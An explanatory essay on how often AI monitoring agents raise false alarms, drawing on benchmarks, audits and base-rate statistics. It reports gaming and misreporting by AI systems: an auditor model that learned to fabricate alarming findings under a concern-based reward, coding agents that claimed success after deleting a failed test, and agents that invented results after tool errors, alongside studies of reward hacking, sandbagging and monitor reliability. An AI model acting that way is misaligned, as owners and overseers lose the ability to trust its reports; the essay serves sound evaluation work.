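Factories had false alarms long before they had AI agents, because sensors on rotating machines feed software that raises an alarm when a reading crosses a limit set by an analyst. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that such systems catch most faults, but that fewer than 20% of their alarms are informative. That figure resembles precision, the share of alarms that are correct, so it doesn't show how often a healthy machine sets off an alarm. It differs from precision because an alarm about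 slight wear can be correct without being useful to the analyst.

The analysts Löwenmark and colleagues interviewed particularly wanted fewer false alarms from faulty cables and sensors. An alarm caused by a broken cable is false if the system is meant to monitor only the bearing, but correct if it is meant to monitor the cable too. Someone has to decide what the system should monitor before counting false alarms.

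### Controls without a fault

The simplest way to count false alarms is to include healthy runs in a test. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with a benchmark called AgentChaosBench. The benchmark used five multi-agent applications, such as one that turns questions into database queries and one that drafts a book. Each application ran on five inputs under eleven conditions. Ten conditions had a planted fault, such as a tool that returned an error, a 15-second delay, or a safety check that let a forbidden request through, and one had none. This gave 275 recorded runs, 25 of them with no planted fault.

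Five models then read a condensed log of each run and ranked the possible diagnoses, including "No Fault". They were judging records of other agents' work rather than monitoring a system themselves.

| Model reading the log | Healthy runs recognised | Unusable answers across all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 of 25 | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14 of 25 | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 of 25 | 33% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 of 25 | 2% |
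| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 22 of 25 | 0% |

Some of the unrecognised healthy runs were not false alarms. Zhang and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it contained no usable ranking, which happened when a model used up its output allowance while still reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B failed to recognise 13 healthy runs, but a third of all its answers were unusable, so it may have given no diagnosis in several of the 13. DeepSeek-v4-pro always gave a usable answer, so its three errors were all false alarms, a rate of 12%.

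Ten of the eleven possible answers were faults, so a model that guessed at random would have recognised only two or three of the 25 healthy runs. The smallest model did no better. "Healthy" means only that the researchers had planted no fault. All the agents in the applications ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can make mistakes, and reporting such a mistake as a fault would have counted as a false alarm.

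A model could score well on the healthy control runs and still diagnose faults poorly. Qwen3-14B recognised 24 of the 25 healthy runs but ranked the right fault first in only 17% of the faulty ones, and the models usually classified runs with a bypassed safety check as healthy. A model that tends to answer "No Fault" will score well on controls whatever the log contains.

Controls matter even more when developers use a test for training. Rosu and Wang (*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden bad behavior. They first tried rewarding it for how concerning its findings were, and then for a correct finding on models that all had hidden bad behavior. Under these rewards, it learned to fabricate alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established.

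A reward based on comparing two investigations worked better, but Rosu and Wang still had to mix in harmless models to keep false positives low. In their best version, harmless models made up half of the training. This comes close to the missing experiment on whether agents that practise only on broken systems learn to see faults everywhere. The main difference is that this agent investigated another model's behavior, not a server.

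### Pairs that share an episode

A paired test compares a faulty run with a healthy version of the same run, so an easy or confusing task affects both sides equally. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduces PA-Fault, a set of 637 such pairs. The runs came from a personal assistant based on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked with simulated personal data. The faults fell into 13 families, with 49 pairs in each. In one family, the assistant reported a change it had failed to save. In others, it made up claims or took a shortcut to satisfy the test.

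The researchers scored each checker by subtracting its false-alarm rate on the healthy versions from its detection rate on the faulty ones:

score = detection rate − false-alarm rate

A checker that flags everything scores 0 (1 − 1), and so does one that flags nothing (0 − 0). A negative score means the checker flags healthy runs more often than faulty ones. All the checkers below used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and judged the assistant's work after the assistant had finished.

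| Checker | Faults detected | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Autorubric, with the full record | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Gandalf, with the full record | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | 0.36 |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

False-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 68% even with the model held constant. In its standard form, Autorubric receives only the assistant's final answer, and it raised false alarms on 68% of healthy runs. The rate fell to 13% when it was given the record of what the assistant had done. A checker that has no record of whether a step took place may well mark it as missing.

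Access to the record did not always help. When the assistant's claims conflicted with what was stored, Autorubric with the full record scored −0.94, so it flagged nearly all the healthy runs in that family and almost none of the faulty ones. Sauron, which checks each claim against its source before using it in a verdict, scored 0.90. The same team designed both Sauron and the test, so a trial on pairs designed by another team would be stronger evidence.

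The score also gives detection and false alarms equal weight, which suits a test where half the runs are faulty but not routine monitoring. Suppose 100 runs in 10,000 have a fault. With the full record, Autorubric would catch 84 of them and raise 1,287 false alarms, while Gandalf would catch 74 and raise 693. Autorubric has the higher score, but many owners would give up ten catches to avoid about 600 false alarms. Even Sauron would raise 198 false alarms along with its 97 correct ones.

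The number of false alarms also depends on who decides that nothing was wrong. In another part of the study, Sauron's verdicts differed from the human ones 65 times on a separate set of 2,586 human-labelled requirements. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 cases and found that Sauron had applied the requirement more strictly than the annotators in 48 of them. In 34 of these, it failed the assistant over the literal wording or a single clause, while the annotators thought the assistant had met the requirement. Only three of the 65 disagreements were about the evidence itself. Stricter annotators would have agreed with some of these alarms, and an instruction to report "anything urgent" leaves far more room for disagreement than a written list of requirements.

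### Planted events in replayed data

Finished records can't show how an agent behaves when data keep arriving and most of them are normal. In *HiMe*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) came closer to a scheduled check. HiMe is a platform for agents that monitor smartwatch data. The researchers replayed recordings of 15 people from three public collections under a simulated clock, so the agent never saw future data. For each model, they planted 47 events, such as a sudden jump in heart rate or a fall in blood oxygen to 86%.

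The agent monitored a person's body through a sensor, not its own system or another agent's record. It used two methods. In polling, it analysed the data every five minutes. In the other, it first wrote simple rules, such as a limit on heart rate, and ordinary code called the agent only when a reading broke one.

| Model | Events found by polling | Events found with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7b | 0% | 29% |
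| Qwen3-8b | 69% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-26b-a4b | 57% | 43% |
| Qwen3-30b-a3b | 58% | 52% |

These shares cover only the events that triggered a rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that a fixed schedule overwhelms smaller models with normal readings, so they miss the critical ones. The rules also cut token use by a factor of 49 to 121.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate, although a judging model marked any unsupported concern as a false alarm, so the comparison is incomplete. Polling every five minutes means 288 checks a day, so at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the wearer would get about three false warnings daily. The rules might prevent most of these by not running the agent while readings are normal, or they might cause more by running it only when something already looks wrong.

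Anyone who repeats the experiment to count false alarms will also have to define a healthy stretch of data. None of the three collections has labels for real abnormalities, and some of the 15 people may have had them. If the agent warned about a racing pulse that the researchers had not planted, the warning could be correct, and someone would have to examine the original recording to find out.

Liu and colleagues measured one form of fabrication. They asked 22 models questions about the recordings and counted how often each gave a number without having run any query or code to support it. Seventeen had a rate of zero, while the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5b, did this 47% of the time. These were not unprompted false alarms, because the agent was answering a question each time, but the rate of invented readings evidently varies between models.

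### Real logs and the 3,000 false alarms

Logs from real use contain no planted faults, so nobody knows in advance which of them contain a problem. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) of the research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents. About 2% contained a severe misrepresentation of success. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted a test that it failed to convert.

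The review did not count false alarms, which would be harder to find in the same logs. A log shows what the agent looked at and what it reported. If the agent reported that a server was down without testing the connection, a later reader cannot tell from the log whether the server was running.

The other obstacle is the volume of material, so researchers have AI models do the reading, and these models raise false alarms of their own. In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The news story appears to be based on a pilot that Hall and Thompson (2026) had published the month before in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

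The auditing models again judged other agents' records, using a collection of logs from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which human reviewers had labelled misconduct. They looked for reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, where it hides what it can do. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, since researchers typically produce such cases by instructing a model to do badly.

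The researchers chose the 5% rate themselves. In a test of this kind, each log gets a score for how suspicious it looks, and the researchers place the cut-off where 5% of innocent logs exceed it. They could have chosen 1%, but the test would then have caught less. An agent that runs on a timer has no comparable setting. Its owner can reword the instructions, but OpenClaw's revisions suggest that nobody can predict how much a new sentence will change the rate.

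At 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 catches, 40% of alarms are correct. This share depends heavily on how common misconduct is. OpenTools gives a catch rate of about 98% for reward hacking. With that rate and 5% false positives, the share of correct alarms would change as follows:

| Share of logs with misconduct | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17% |
| 3.3% | 40% |
| 20% | 83% |

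The same auditor could therefore look useless in one company and excellent in another. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The estimate works because known errors can be subtracted. Let r be the share of logs that the auditor flags, d its detection rate and f its false-positive rate. The share p that really contain misconduct is then

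p = (r − f) ÷ (d − f)

If the auditor flags 8% of logs, p = (8 − 5) ÷ (98 − 5), or about 3.2%. An operator could use the same formula to estimate how many of an agent's alarms are false without investigating each one. The operator would need d and f for that agent, but nobody has measured f for scheduled checks.

Developers can also get data from their own users' conversations. OpenAI describes a method called Deployment Simulation, which feeds the start of real conversations to a new model before release and records how often it misbehaves. Normally only the company itself could do this, because the conversations are private, but a test using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, predicted real failure rates surprisingly well.

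A developer could use the method to measure a false-alarm rate by replaying the openings of scheduled runs instead of chats, and could then publish the rate in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model. WildChat would not be enough for this because its conversations start with a person's request, whereas a timer starts scheduled runs. The replay would also need working tools, because the agent must be able to inspect the server before anyone can fault it for misreporting what is there.

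### How many healthy runs are enough?

Small tests give poor estimates of how often false alarms happen, and even a low rate per check can produce many false alarms a week. Suppose an agent raises one false alarm in 20 checks of a healthy system. The observed rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. At 48 checks a day, the true rate could be anywhere from one false alarm every 16 days to 12 a day.

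A test with no false alarms at all leaves a similar doubt. If the true rate is p and the checks are independent, the chance of n silent checks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Healthy checks, all silent | Highest plausible rate | At 48 checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 7 a day |
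| 60 | 5% | 2 or 3 a day |
| 300 | 1% | one every 2 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | one every 3 weeks |

The 25 controls in AgentChaosBench are too few to rank its two best models. Qwen3-14B made one error, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 20%, and DeepSeek-v4-pro made three, which is consistent with a rate between 3% and 31%.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses ordinary code to check agents' work, and two of the checks raised no false alarms in healthy runs. One recalculates the total that an agent reports from the results its tools returned, and it raised none in 63 runs. Another tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can produce, and it raised none in 1,825. Because the sample sizes differ, by the rule above the true rate could be as high as 4.8% for the first check but only 0.16% for the second.

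A false-alarm rate, even one from a large sample, applies only to the set-up in which it was measured. Dubey also tried a statistical monitor that learns what normal runs look like. When trained on one model's runs, it raised false alarms on 75% of another model's healthy runs, although the tasks and tools were the same. An operator who changes the model behind an agent should therefore expect to measure the rate again.

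Fabrications are only some of all false alarms, so they are harder to count. For a study of invented results, Dubey set a minimum of ten cases in advance. The 55 runs produced two, so Dubey made no claim about how well the monitor detects them. At that rate, ten cases would have taken about 275 runs.

The formula 3 ÷ n also assumes that each check is a fresh trial, but repeated checks by one agent are not, because they can share the same history. Statisticians correct for this by shrinking the sample. With m checks in each day and a correlation of ρ between checks on the same day,

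effective number of checks = total checks ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

An agent that checks every half hour makes 1,440 checks in a 30-day month. If the correlation between checks on the same day (ρ) is 0.5, those checks provide only as much information as about 59 independent ones. After a month with no false alarms, the highest plausible false-alarm rate would then be 5%, compared with 0.2% if all the checks were independent. Running many agents for one day each would give better evidence than running one agent for a month.

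### A test for unprompted false alarms

A direct test would run an agent on a timer in the harness that people use in practice, with its own files, jobs and inbox to watch. Its instructions would specify what to check and how to stay silent, as OpenClaw's sample monitor does. The agent would not get a ticket or an answer form with a box for the root cause. Each run would start in a fresh session on a different copy of the system, so that no two runs share a history.

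| State of the system | Runs |
|---|---|
| Healthy, with nothing unusual | 1,000 |
| Healthy, with harmless oddities such as a time-out followed by a successful retry | 1,000 |
| Healthy, with an old alert for a fault that someone has repaired | 1,000 |
| One planted fault | 600 |

Reporting the three healthy groups separately would keep a low false alarm rate on a spotless test machine from masking higher rates in the other groups. If a group produced no alarms, its true rate would probably be below 0.3%, or one false alarm a week at 48 checks a day. If it produced ten, the rate would lie between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The planted faults would expose an agent that stays silent, and some of them should produce no error message. With 600 planted faults, the detection rate would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

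Fresh sessions can't show how a false belief builds up over a day, so a second part would run 60 agents through 48 checks each, with each agent keeping one continuous history. This part would count agents that raised at least one false alarm, not individual messages. Based on OpenClaw's estimates of session size, the 3,600 fresh runs would use at most 18 million tokens, and the 2,880 checks with a long history would use a little under 300 million.

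Labelling should start before the agent runs, with a script that tests every service, file and job on the list and saves the results. The script would repeat the tests after the run. If it found a real fault that nobody had planted, the researchers would move that run to the faulty group before reading the agent's message. The harness would record whether each check ran, so that a crashed run would not be counted as one where the agent correctly stayed silent.

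Two people who don't know which group a run belongs to would then read every message the agent tried to send, including those the harness dropped. A message would count as an alarm if it claimed that something had failed or asked the owner to fix something. The readers would compare each claim with the saved state, the full context and the list of commands, and sort the false alarms into misreadings, fabrications and misattributions. A third person would settle disagreements, and the published results would include the number of disagreements.

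A model could help find the relevant lines in the logs, but it should not decide the labels. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts when it investigated a hack of Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents. According to Hall and Thompson, METR's investigators warned that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing without questioning it. A model that did the same when labelling would accept a well-written error report and mark the false alarm as correct. People could label the alarms instead, because the 3,000 healthy runs would produce only about 30 at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

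## Does the cause lie in the model or in its surroundings?

If the harness causes false alarms by giving the model misleading text, cleaning that text should remove the alarms for every model. If the model is the cause, some models should raise far more false alarms than others even when they run in the same harness and read the same text. Both could contribute, in which case cleaner text might reduce false alarms for every model but still leave large differences between models.

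The incidents described so far do not show whether the cause lies in the model or in its surroundings. The patterns Wei Wu targeted became rarer in one job after the remedies, but Wu did not test a range of models on the same polluted text. In AI Village, Gemini agents blamed the system more readily than Claude agents did, but each agent had its own memory, so they were not reading the same text.

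### Seventeen models in one harness

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models in a single harness. Its benchmark, AutoBuddy-Bench, simulated a company with six months of emails, chats, meetings and documents. The agent read one employee's workspace as it stood on a given day, listed the employee's outstanding tasks without being told what they were, and then tried to do them. The benchmark had 94 of these workspaces, containing 120 real tasks in total, and each model went through all of them three times.

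Over the 51 runs, the agents listed 1,663 tasks that did not exist or belonged to someone else, about 33 per run. In 60% of these cases, the employee's side had already dealt with the request. Another 28% were requests to a colleague, and 13% came from background material that contained no request.

A false task resembles a false alarm in that an agent reports, without being asked about it, that something needs attention when nothing does. But deciding who should answer an email is a different judgement from deciding whether a server is working. Most of the false tasks were also misreadings rather than fabrications, since 99.6% of the records that agents cited existed.

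The table shows eight of the models, with average counts per run. The counts are rounded, so some rows do not add up exactly.

| Model | Overall score | Real tasks missed | Already answered | A colleague's | No request | All false tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.70 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.68 | 3 | 28 | 17 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
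| Grok 4.7 | 0.64 | 7 | 68 | 2 | 4 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.59 | 18 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 48 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.54 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.30 | 36 | 8 | 35 | 0 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.23 | 60 | 38 | 71 | 18 | 127 |

GPT-5.6 Sol listed the fewest false tasks of all 17 models, about one for every 14 workspaces. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed the most, more than one per workspace. Haiku also missed the most real tasks, so a readiness to list doubtful tasks does not fully explain its false ones.

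Stronger models did not consistently list fewer false tasks. The six models with the highest overall scores averaged 33 per run, the next seven averaged 18, and the weakest four averaged 57. This is partly because the overall score measures only how well an agent found and completed the real tasks, so Grok 4.7 could reopen 68 answered requests per run without losing points.

The answered requests come closest in this test to polluted context. Each was a true message that no longer applied, like an old alert for a fault that someone has since repaired. When GPT-5.6 Sol listed an answered request, it treated the request as still open 9% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 99% of the time. These percentages exclude any answered requests that a model read and correctly ignored. Still, the models differed sharply in the same harness, which is consistent with the model being a cause.

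A test with one harness can't show how much the harness contributed. The agent's instructions in AutoBuddy were never to drop a direct request just because another record made it look like a duplicate, which may have encouraged some models to reopen finished work. Different instructions might have reduced the count for all 17 models. Every workspace also contained at least one real task, so the test included no equivalent of a check on a healthy server.

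### One model in four harnesses

Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) held the model constant in part of *Agent Meltdowns*. They gave simple tasks, such as summarising a file, to agents running on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. They then simulated harmless errors, such as a missing file, a denied permission or a web address that returned 404 ("not found"). In about 65% of 2,000 runs with an error, the agent then did something unsafe or misleading. Much of the study concerns those actions, but it also shows how agents interpreted the error.

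In the largest comparison, GPT-5 encountered the same 404 error 120 times and a rate-limit error ("too many requests") 18 times in each of four harnesses. The table shows how many runs contained a false or unsupported claim of medium or high severity.

| Harness | 404 error | Rate-limit error |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 80 of 120 | 14 of 18 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | 2 of 120 | 2 of 18 |
| Claw Code | 2 of 120 | 0 of 18 |
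| Magentic-One | 1 of 120 | 0 of 18 |

Changing only the harness raised GPT-5's rate of unfounded claims after a 404 error from about 1% to 67% in Codex. The rate includes invented successes as well as unfounded statements that a file does not exist, so it is not a false-alarm rate. The study does not identify what in Codex made the difference. Flagged Codex runs with the 404 error averaged 94% fewer steps than runs without it, so GPT-5 may have stopped early and stated a conclusion it had not checked. GPT-5 made no such claims in Codex when a local file was missing.

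Two of the transcripts show errors that agents misread. In one, GPT-5 could not fetch a data file, retrieved a search page instead, analysed the page's code as if it were the data, and reported success. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 got a 404 for a file that had never existed and decided that the network was blocking the site. The test software really was intercepting requests to that site, but removing the interception would not have produced the file. The agent saved its finding about the network in a memory file that later sessions could read.

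The researchers also checked 406 successful runs without a simulated error, and their grading model flagged only three questionable behaviors of any kind. This suggests that false claims were rare when nothing went wrong. But a run in which the agent raised a false alarm instead of finishing the task might not have counted as successful, so the check could have missed some false alarms.

### Why comparisons of models and harnesses disagree

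Studies of agents' general success have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model or its surroundings matter more. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) ran 12 models in OpenClaw, and their pass rates ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 percentage points. Changing the harness moved the pass rate by only 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 for Claude Opus 4.7. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), which covers coding agents, attributes 81% of the variation in ability to the model, 14% to the harness and 5% to particular pairings of the two. The margins of error are wide, and the harness's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

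*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found the reverse in a test of three models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks. The harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as the model, and changing the harness often reversed the ranking of two models.

The choice of models explains much of this disagreement. The last study picked three models for their similar scores on a public leaderboard, which left little difference between models to find. *Agents' Last Exam* included both strong and weak ones. A figure such as 81% therefore describes the models and harnesses compared, and would change with a different selection. The same is true of the wide spread in AutoBuddy-Bench, which included several small, cheap models.

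An agent's success rate is also a poor guide to how often it fabricates. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found that the type of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication between runs, 1.6 times as much as the model (3.8%). Most of the variation came from something else, such as the task or chance. DeepSeek's model fabricated an answer in 5.5% of runs with a fault, compared with 19–26% for the other three models, but its rate was 27.2% when the fault was partial data.

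### The same history, cleaned for several models

*When History Lies* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, came closer to testing both predictions at once. The researchers took customer-service conversations about flights and shopping and prepared three versions of the history before the same request. The first was the original. The second added a misleading passage, such as a failed tool call or an unsupported claim that a job was complete. The third contained only a summary of reliable facts. The correct next step was the same in all three.

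Each score below averages two percentages: how often the model made exactly the right tool call when it needed one, and how often it made no call when it didn't need one.

| Model | Misleading history | Original history | Reliable facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.2 | 67.1 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9 | 84.2 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 71.7 | 87.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.9 | 58.3 | 66.1 |

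Replacing the misleading history with reliable facts improved every model's result by 9 to 27 points. The gap between the best and worst models barely changed, from 22 points with the misleading history to 23 with the reliable facts. If false alarms follow the same pattern as tool calls, both predictions are partly right.

The team also trained the smallest model to imitate a teacher of the same size that saw only the reliable facts. With the misleading passage still in its history, the trained model scored 87.0, higher than the untrained model scored with clean facts. Instructing the untrained model to ignore failed or irrelevant history raised its score only from 47.2 to 48.5. Changing the context and retraining the model can both fix the same failure, so a fix to either one does not show that it was the only cause.

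A long history can also reduce a model's accuracy even when nothing in it is misleading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, using a simple task in which models kept a running total over many turns. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with their own, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A drop in accuracy after a history of correct answers pointed to length, and a further drop as they added errors pointed to the errors.

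Length and earlier errors each hurt performance in some models. Very large models that answered without reasoning first had almost no trouble with length, but still did worse as the errors in their history increased. Given the same history, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering held steady, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Keeping a total is much simpler than watching a server, though. The reasoning models' written thoughts did not refer back to their earlier answers, and a monitoring agent that ignored its history would also miss a useful note about planned repairs. Huang and colleagues found cases in which a newer model, GPT-5.2, was still misled by its own earlier replies.

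### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on false alarms. It would take several models through scheduled checks of the same healthy system, in one harness, under four conditions:

| | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean context** | Today's checklist and logs | The same, after weeks of quiet checks |
| **Polluted context** | Today's checklist and logs, plus an old alert for a repaired fault | The same, with the old alert among weeks of quiet checks |

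In the clean conditions, a neutral message of the same length would replace the alert, so that only the content differed. The experiment would also include some runs with real faults. Five models, each with 1,000 healthy runs per condition, would make 20,000 healthy runs. By OpenClaw's estimates of session size, these would use about a billion tokens, nearly all of them for the long histories.

Kraishan's released data on six models could provide a rough first estimate for the clean, short condition. The full grid could produce several patterns:

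| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Every model raises alarms with polluted context and almost none with clean context | The surroundings are the cause, and cleaning helps whichever model the operator uses |
| Models differ sharply, but each has the same rate in all four conditions | The model is the cause, and cleaning does not help |
| Pollution raises the rate for some models and not for others | The causes combine, and an operator can change either |
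| Long histories raise the rate even when they are clean | Length is a cause, and fresh sessions help |
| The old alert does less harm in a long history | Quiet checks dilute it, so deleting them could backfire |
| No model raises many alarms in any condition | The cause is something the grid holds constant, such as a vague checklist or a tool that is hard to use |

The grid varies only the text that the harness supplies. GPT-5's results in Codex suggest that other features of a harness can matter too, so researchers would need to repeat at least part of the grid in a second harness.

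### How the two causes can combine

Suppose the experiment gave these invented rates for two models, in false alarms per 1,000 healthy checks:

| | Clean context | Polluted context |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 10 |
| Model B | 10 | 90 |

An operator who runs Model B with polluted context gets about four false alarms a day at 48 checks. Cleaning the context cuts the rate from 90 to 10, so the context seems to have caused 89% of the alarms. Switching to Model A instead also cuts it from 90 to 10, so the model seems to have caused 89% as well. The two figures add up to 178%, because they count many of the same alarms twice:

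90 = 2 + 8 + 8 + 72

Model A raises 2 false alarms with clean context and 10 with polluted context. Model B raises 10 with clean context and 90 with polluted context. Of those 90, 72 occur only when Model B is combined with polluted context, so either cleaning the context or switching to Model A removes them.

Once the operator has applied one remedy, the other prevents only 8 more alarms per 1,000 checks, instead of 80. Researchers comparing the two models would therefore find a difference of 8 in a clean system and 80 in a polluted one.

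## How much should an operator trust an agent's alarm?

Cleaner context and a better model can both lower the false-alarm rate, but the operator still has to decide what to do when the agent reports a full disk at 3 a.m. That decision depends on precision, the share of alarms that are real, which can be low even if the agent rarely makes a mistake.

### One month of half-hourly checks

An agent that runs every 30 minutes makes 1,440 checks in 30 days. Suppose that a real fault exists during one of them, that the agent reports 90% of real faults, and that it raises a false alarm in 2% of checks on a healthy system. On average, the operator can then expect

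true alarms = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false alarms = 1,439 × 0.02 ≈ 29

alarm precision = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 28.8) ≈ 3%

Although the agent is right in 98% of its checks, 97% of its alarms are false. The assumed 2% error rate matches that of the best checker Sanayei and colleagues tested, so it is not harsh on the agent.

Better detection hardly helps. An agent that caught every fault would add only a tenth of a true alarm per month, and its precision would still be about 3%. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

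| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 30 days | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29 | 3% |
| 0.5% | 7 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 38% |
| 0.0625% | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 86% |

For half of its alarms to be real, the agent can raise at most one false alarm per 1,600 checks of a healthy system, a rate of about 0.06%. To be reasonably sure the rate is that low, an operator would need about 4,800 checks of a healthy system without an alarm, which would take 100 days, or longer if the checks share a history.

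The example assumes that the fault lasts for only one check. If the disk stays full for six hours, 12 checks run during that time, and the agent sends about 11 true messages that month alongside the 29 false ones. Precision per message rises to 27%. But all 11 true messages concern the same disk, so if the false alarms are unrelated, the operator must still investigate 29 false problems and one real one.

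Silence is much more reliable than an alarm. In the original example, a silent check has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of having missed a fault. This is mostly because faults are rare, so it is weak evidence of the agent's skill. An agent that never reported anything would miss a fault in only one check out of 1,440.

### Base rates

The base rate is the share of checks in which a fault exists, and judging an alarm without considering it is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson showed how much the base rate matters for software that watches for break-ins to computer systems.

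Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive greatly outnumber the sick.

The main example is a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. Its machines log about a million records a day, and two attempted break-ins affect about 20 of those records. Even if the software detected every attempt, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. An agent that checks every half hour has an easier job, because one fault in 1,440 checks is a base rate about 35 times as high, but the false-alarm rate is still the main influence on how many of its alarms are real.

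Axelsson doubted that staff would tolerate even a precision of 50%. No experiments had tested this for intrusion detection, but research on power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half of its alarms are false. They may then ignore every alarm, even if there are few enough to investigate.

An attacker can exploit the distrust that false alarms create. Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the point that intruders should test an alarm system while a building is in normal use, because staff who are used to false alarms are more likely to ignore another one. Similarly, an outsider who can plant misleading text in an agent's logs could provoke a week of false alarms before the real attack.

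### A second check, and a second opinion

The calculation is easier to extend when written as odds:

odds that an alarm is real = odds of a fault × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

In the example, the odds of a fault are 1 to 1,439 and the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45, so the odds that an alarm is real are about 1 to 32.

Suppose every alarm must pass a second check before it reaches the operator, and the check passes 95% of true alarms and 5% of false ones. The ratio of these rates is 19, which raises the odds that an alarm is true to 19 to 32, or a precision of about 37%. The operator receives about two messages a month instead of 30. But the second check also stops one true alarm in 20, so the share of real faults that reach the operator falls from 90% to 85.5%.

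The easiest second check is to ask the same model whether it is sure, but with the same context it is likely to repeat its mistake. This matters because the 5% in the example refers to healthy systems on which the agent has already raised a false alarm. If an old alert in the chat history led the model to report a full disk, that alert is still there when it rereads the history, along with its own report, which makes the mistake look better supported.

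Suppose that asking again confirms 95% of true alarms and 80% of false ones. Precision then rises only from 3% to 3.6%. The 80% is invented, but an operator could measure the real figure by saving false alarms with the context that produced them and counting how many the second check confirms.

A second check can use the same model if it starts in a fresh session and collects its own evidence, for example by measuring the free disk space again. This should catch errors caused by an old alert, but it would not reliably catch errors in how the model interprets the evidence. The advertising agent that inferred products from campaign names could well have made the same inference in a fresh session. A few lines of code comparing the two product fields would have avoided that error.

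### How people respond to false alarms

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether false alarms or missed failures do more to damage how people use an alarm in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (technical report 2006, journal article 2007). They separated two kinds of trust. Compliance is how readily people act when the alarm sounds, and reliance is how much they leave monitoring to the alarm while it is silent. Earlier theory implied that false alarms should reduce only compliance and that misses should reduce only reliance.

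Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they also watched a gauge, which was deliberately hard to read, to judge whether its value had left a safe range. There were 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left the range in half of them. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

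The last column of the table is a standard measure of how well people told failures from healthy trials, and higher is better.

| Alarm | Average response time to a failure | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 2.61 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 2.04 |

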